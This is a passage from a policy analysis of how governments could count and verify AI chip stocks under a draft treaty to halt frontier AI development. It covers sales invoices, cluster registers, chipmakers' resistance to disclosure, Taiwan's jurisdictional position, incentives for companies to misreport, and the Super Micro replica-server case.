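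The number of unrecorded chips doesn't fall in this calculation, and the draft treaty argues that the danger depends on the number as well as the share. If owners had hidden 1% of the original stock, they would have 450,000 H100e. Three years later, those chips would be less than 0.1% of the world total. But at the speeds assumed in the draft, they could still perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for a single training run, in under 40 minutes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that many operations to train.

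Hidden chips could also become more useful over time. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Its restrictions on AI research are partly meant to stop that trend.

### Reconstructing the stock already sold

Old invoices could give a much more accurate count of existing chips than revenue estimates can. Invoices from January 2024 onward would account for roughly 96% of the late-October stock, because chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e.

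Sales records can't show which chips still work or where they are now. Owners may have thrown away many of the chips from 2022 and 2023 without telling anyone. A gap of up to 1.6 million H100e between sales and declarations could therefore have an innocent explanation, even though 1.6 million H100e is more than the capacity of the largest known AI data center.

The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100e, with the type, quantity and location of its chips. According to estimates in its appendix, however, authorities would have clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day and those above 100 H100e by day 100, but would need two years to find the smallest. Most of the computing power would come under monitoring quickly because it is concentrated in large sites.

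### Secrecy and jurisdiction

Chipmakers have resisted this kind of disclosure before. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked companies for supply-chain data. Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea objected, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). The Japan Times (2021) reported that TSMC responded without customer-specific information and that South Korea's finance ministry called its companies' replies a "voluntary submission." Samsung also withheld customer information, citing its contracts, according to BNN Bloomberg.

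A government could count total output without customers' names, but it would need them to trace chips beyond the factory. Model names are almost as revealing, because the number of B300 packages shows how many Nvidia ordered. The government could keep these details confidential and publish one total in H100 equivalents (H100e).

Under the existing foundry rule, a designer must agree to the disclosure before it can become authorized, so the foundry can report the designer's orders without breaking their contract. BIS can impose such terms on TSMC because US rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

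An international body wouldn't have that power. South Korea could join an agreement and require Samsung and SK Hynix to report, but Taiwan's diplomatic status would make it difficult for Taiwan to join. The draft treaty cites nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

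Taiwan might find the AI version harder to accept, because it would be giving its most important company's production records to a body that Beijing helped control. The draft's governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

### Factories outside the agreement

A country that didn't share its factories' records could keep making chips without reporting them. Sastry and colleagues argue that a newcomer would struggle to make untraced "ghost chips" because building a factory near the state of the art is so difficult. That argument doesn't apply to China, which already has factories that make Huawei's accelerators. If China didn't take part, analysts would still have to estimate its output from memory supplies and industry reports.

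Under the draft treaty, members would by default deny sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. This could slow the growth of non-members' output, but it wouldn't reveal how much their existing plants produced. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect secret factories to become more feasible if smaller numbers of weaker chips become dangerous.

### Incentives to misreport

Companies have little reason to falsify production figures that the government uses only for statistics. Once it uses them for enforcement, the temptation depends on the rule:

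| Rule | Who might misreport | Likely false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip production | Packager | Good chips failed |
| H200 exports capped at half of US shipments | Exporter | US shipments were larger |
| License required above a performance limit | Designer | The chip is weaker |
| Chips must stay at a declared site | Data center operator | Missing chips are still there |

BIS has warned about false performance claims. A customer could order a die that looks harmless and have another company combine it with others in a more powerful package. Contracts could also prevent the foundry from examining the design. BIS therefore prefers facts that manufacturers can check themselves, such as the process used to make the die and the number of transistors in the finished package.

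The Super Micro case shows how someone could fake a data center's inventory. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, examine the stickers for tampering and check company representatives' credentials against those the company submitted in advance.

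Al Ramiah and colleagues propose punishing false reports with fines, market bans or the loss of export privileges. Comparing records from two companies also deters false reports, but it works best when the companies are independent. Samsung makes and packages both memory and logic chips, so it could alter several records at once. A government that controlled its whole chip industry could do the same, and inspectors would have only physical evidence to check its figures against.

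### What a government planning a halt would need

A government planning to halt frontier AI development could use estimates alone to identify the companies that had to take part, decide how many inspectors to hire, and send the first inspectors to the largest data centers. It could also order chip plants to stop without knowing their exact output, and inspectors could see whether the production lines were running.

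The government would need factory production records to verify that another country had declared all its chips. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the computing power available to China is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100 equivalents. If China declared 2 million, the estimate couldn't show whether it had hidden another 2 million. The government would also need production records to enforce a limit on production, or to prove that the chips a company destroyed were the ones on its register.

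If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, each month of delay in factory reporting after late October 2026 would add about 3.7 million H100e to the stock that has to be reconstructed without production records. If reporting began now and growth continued at that rate, a government that decided on a halt two years later would have production records for about 85% of the world's AI computing power.
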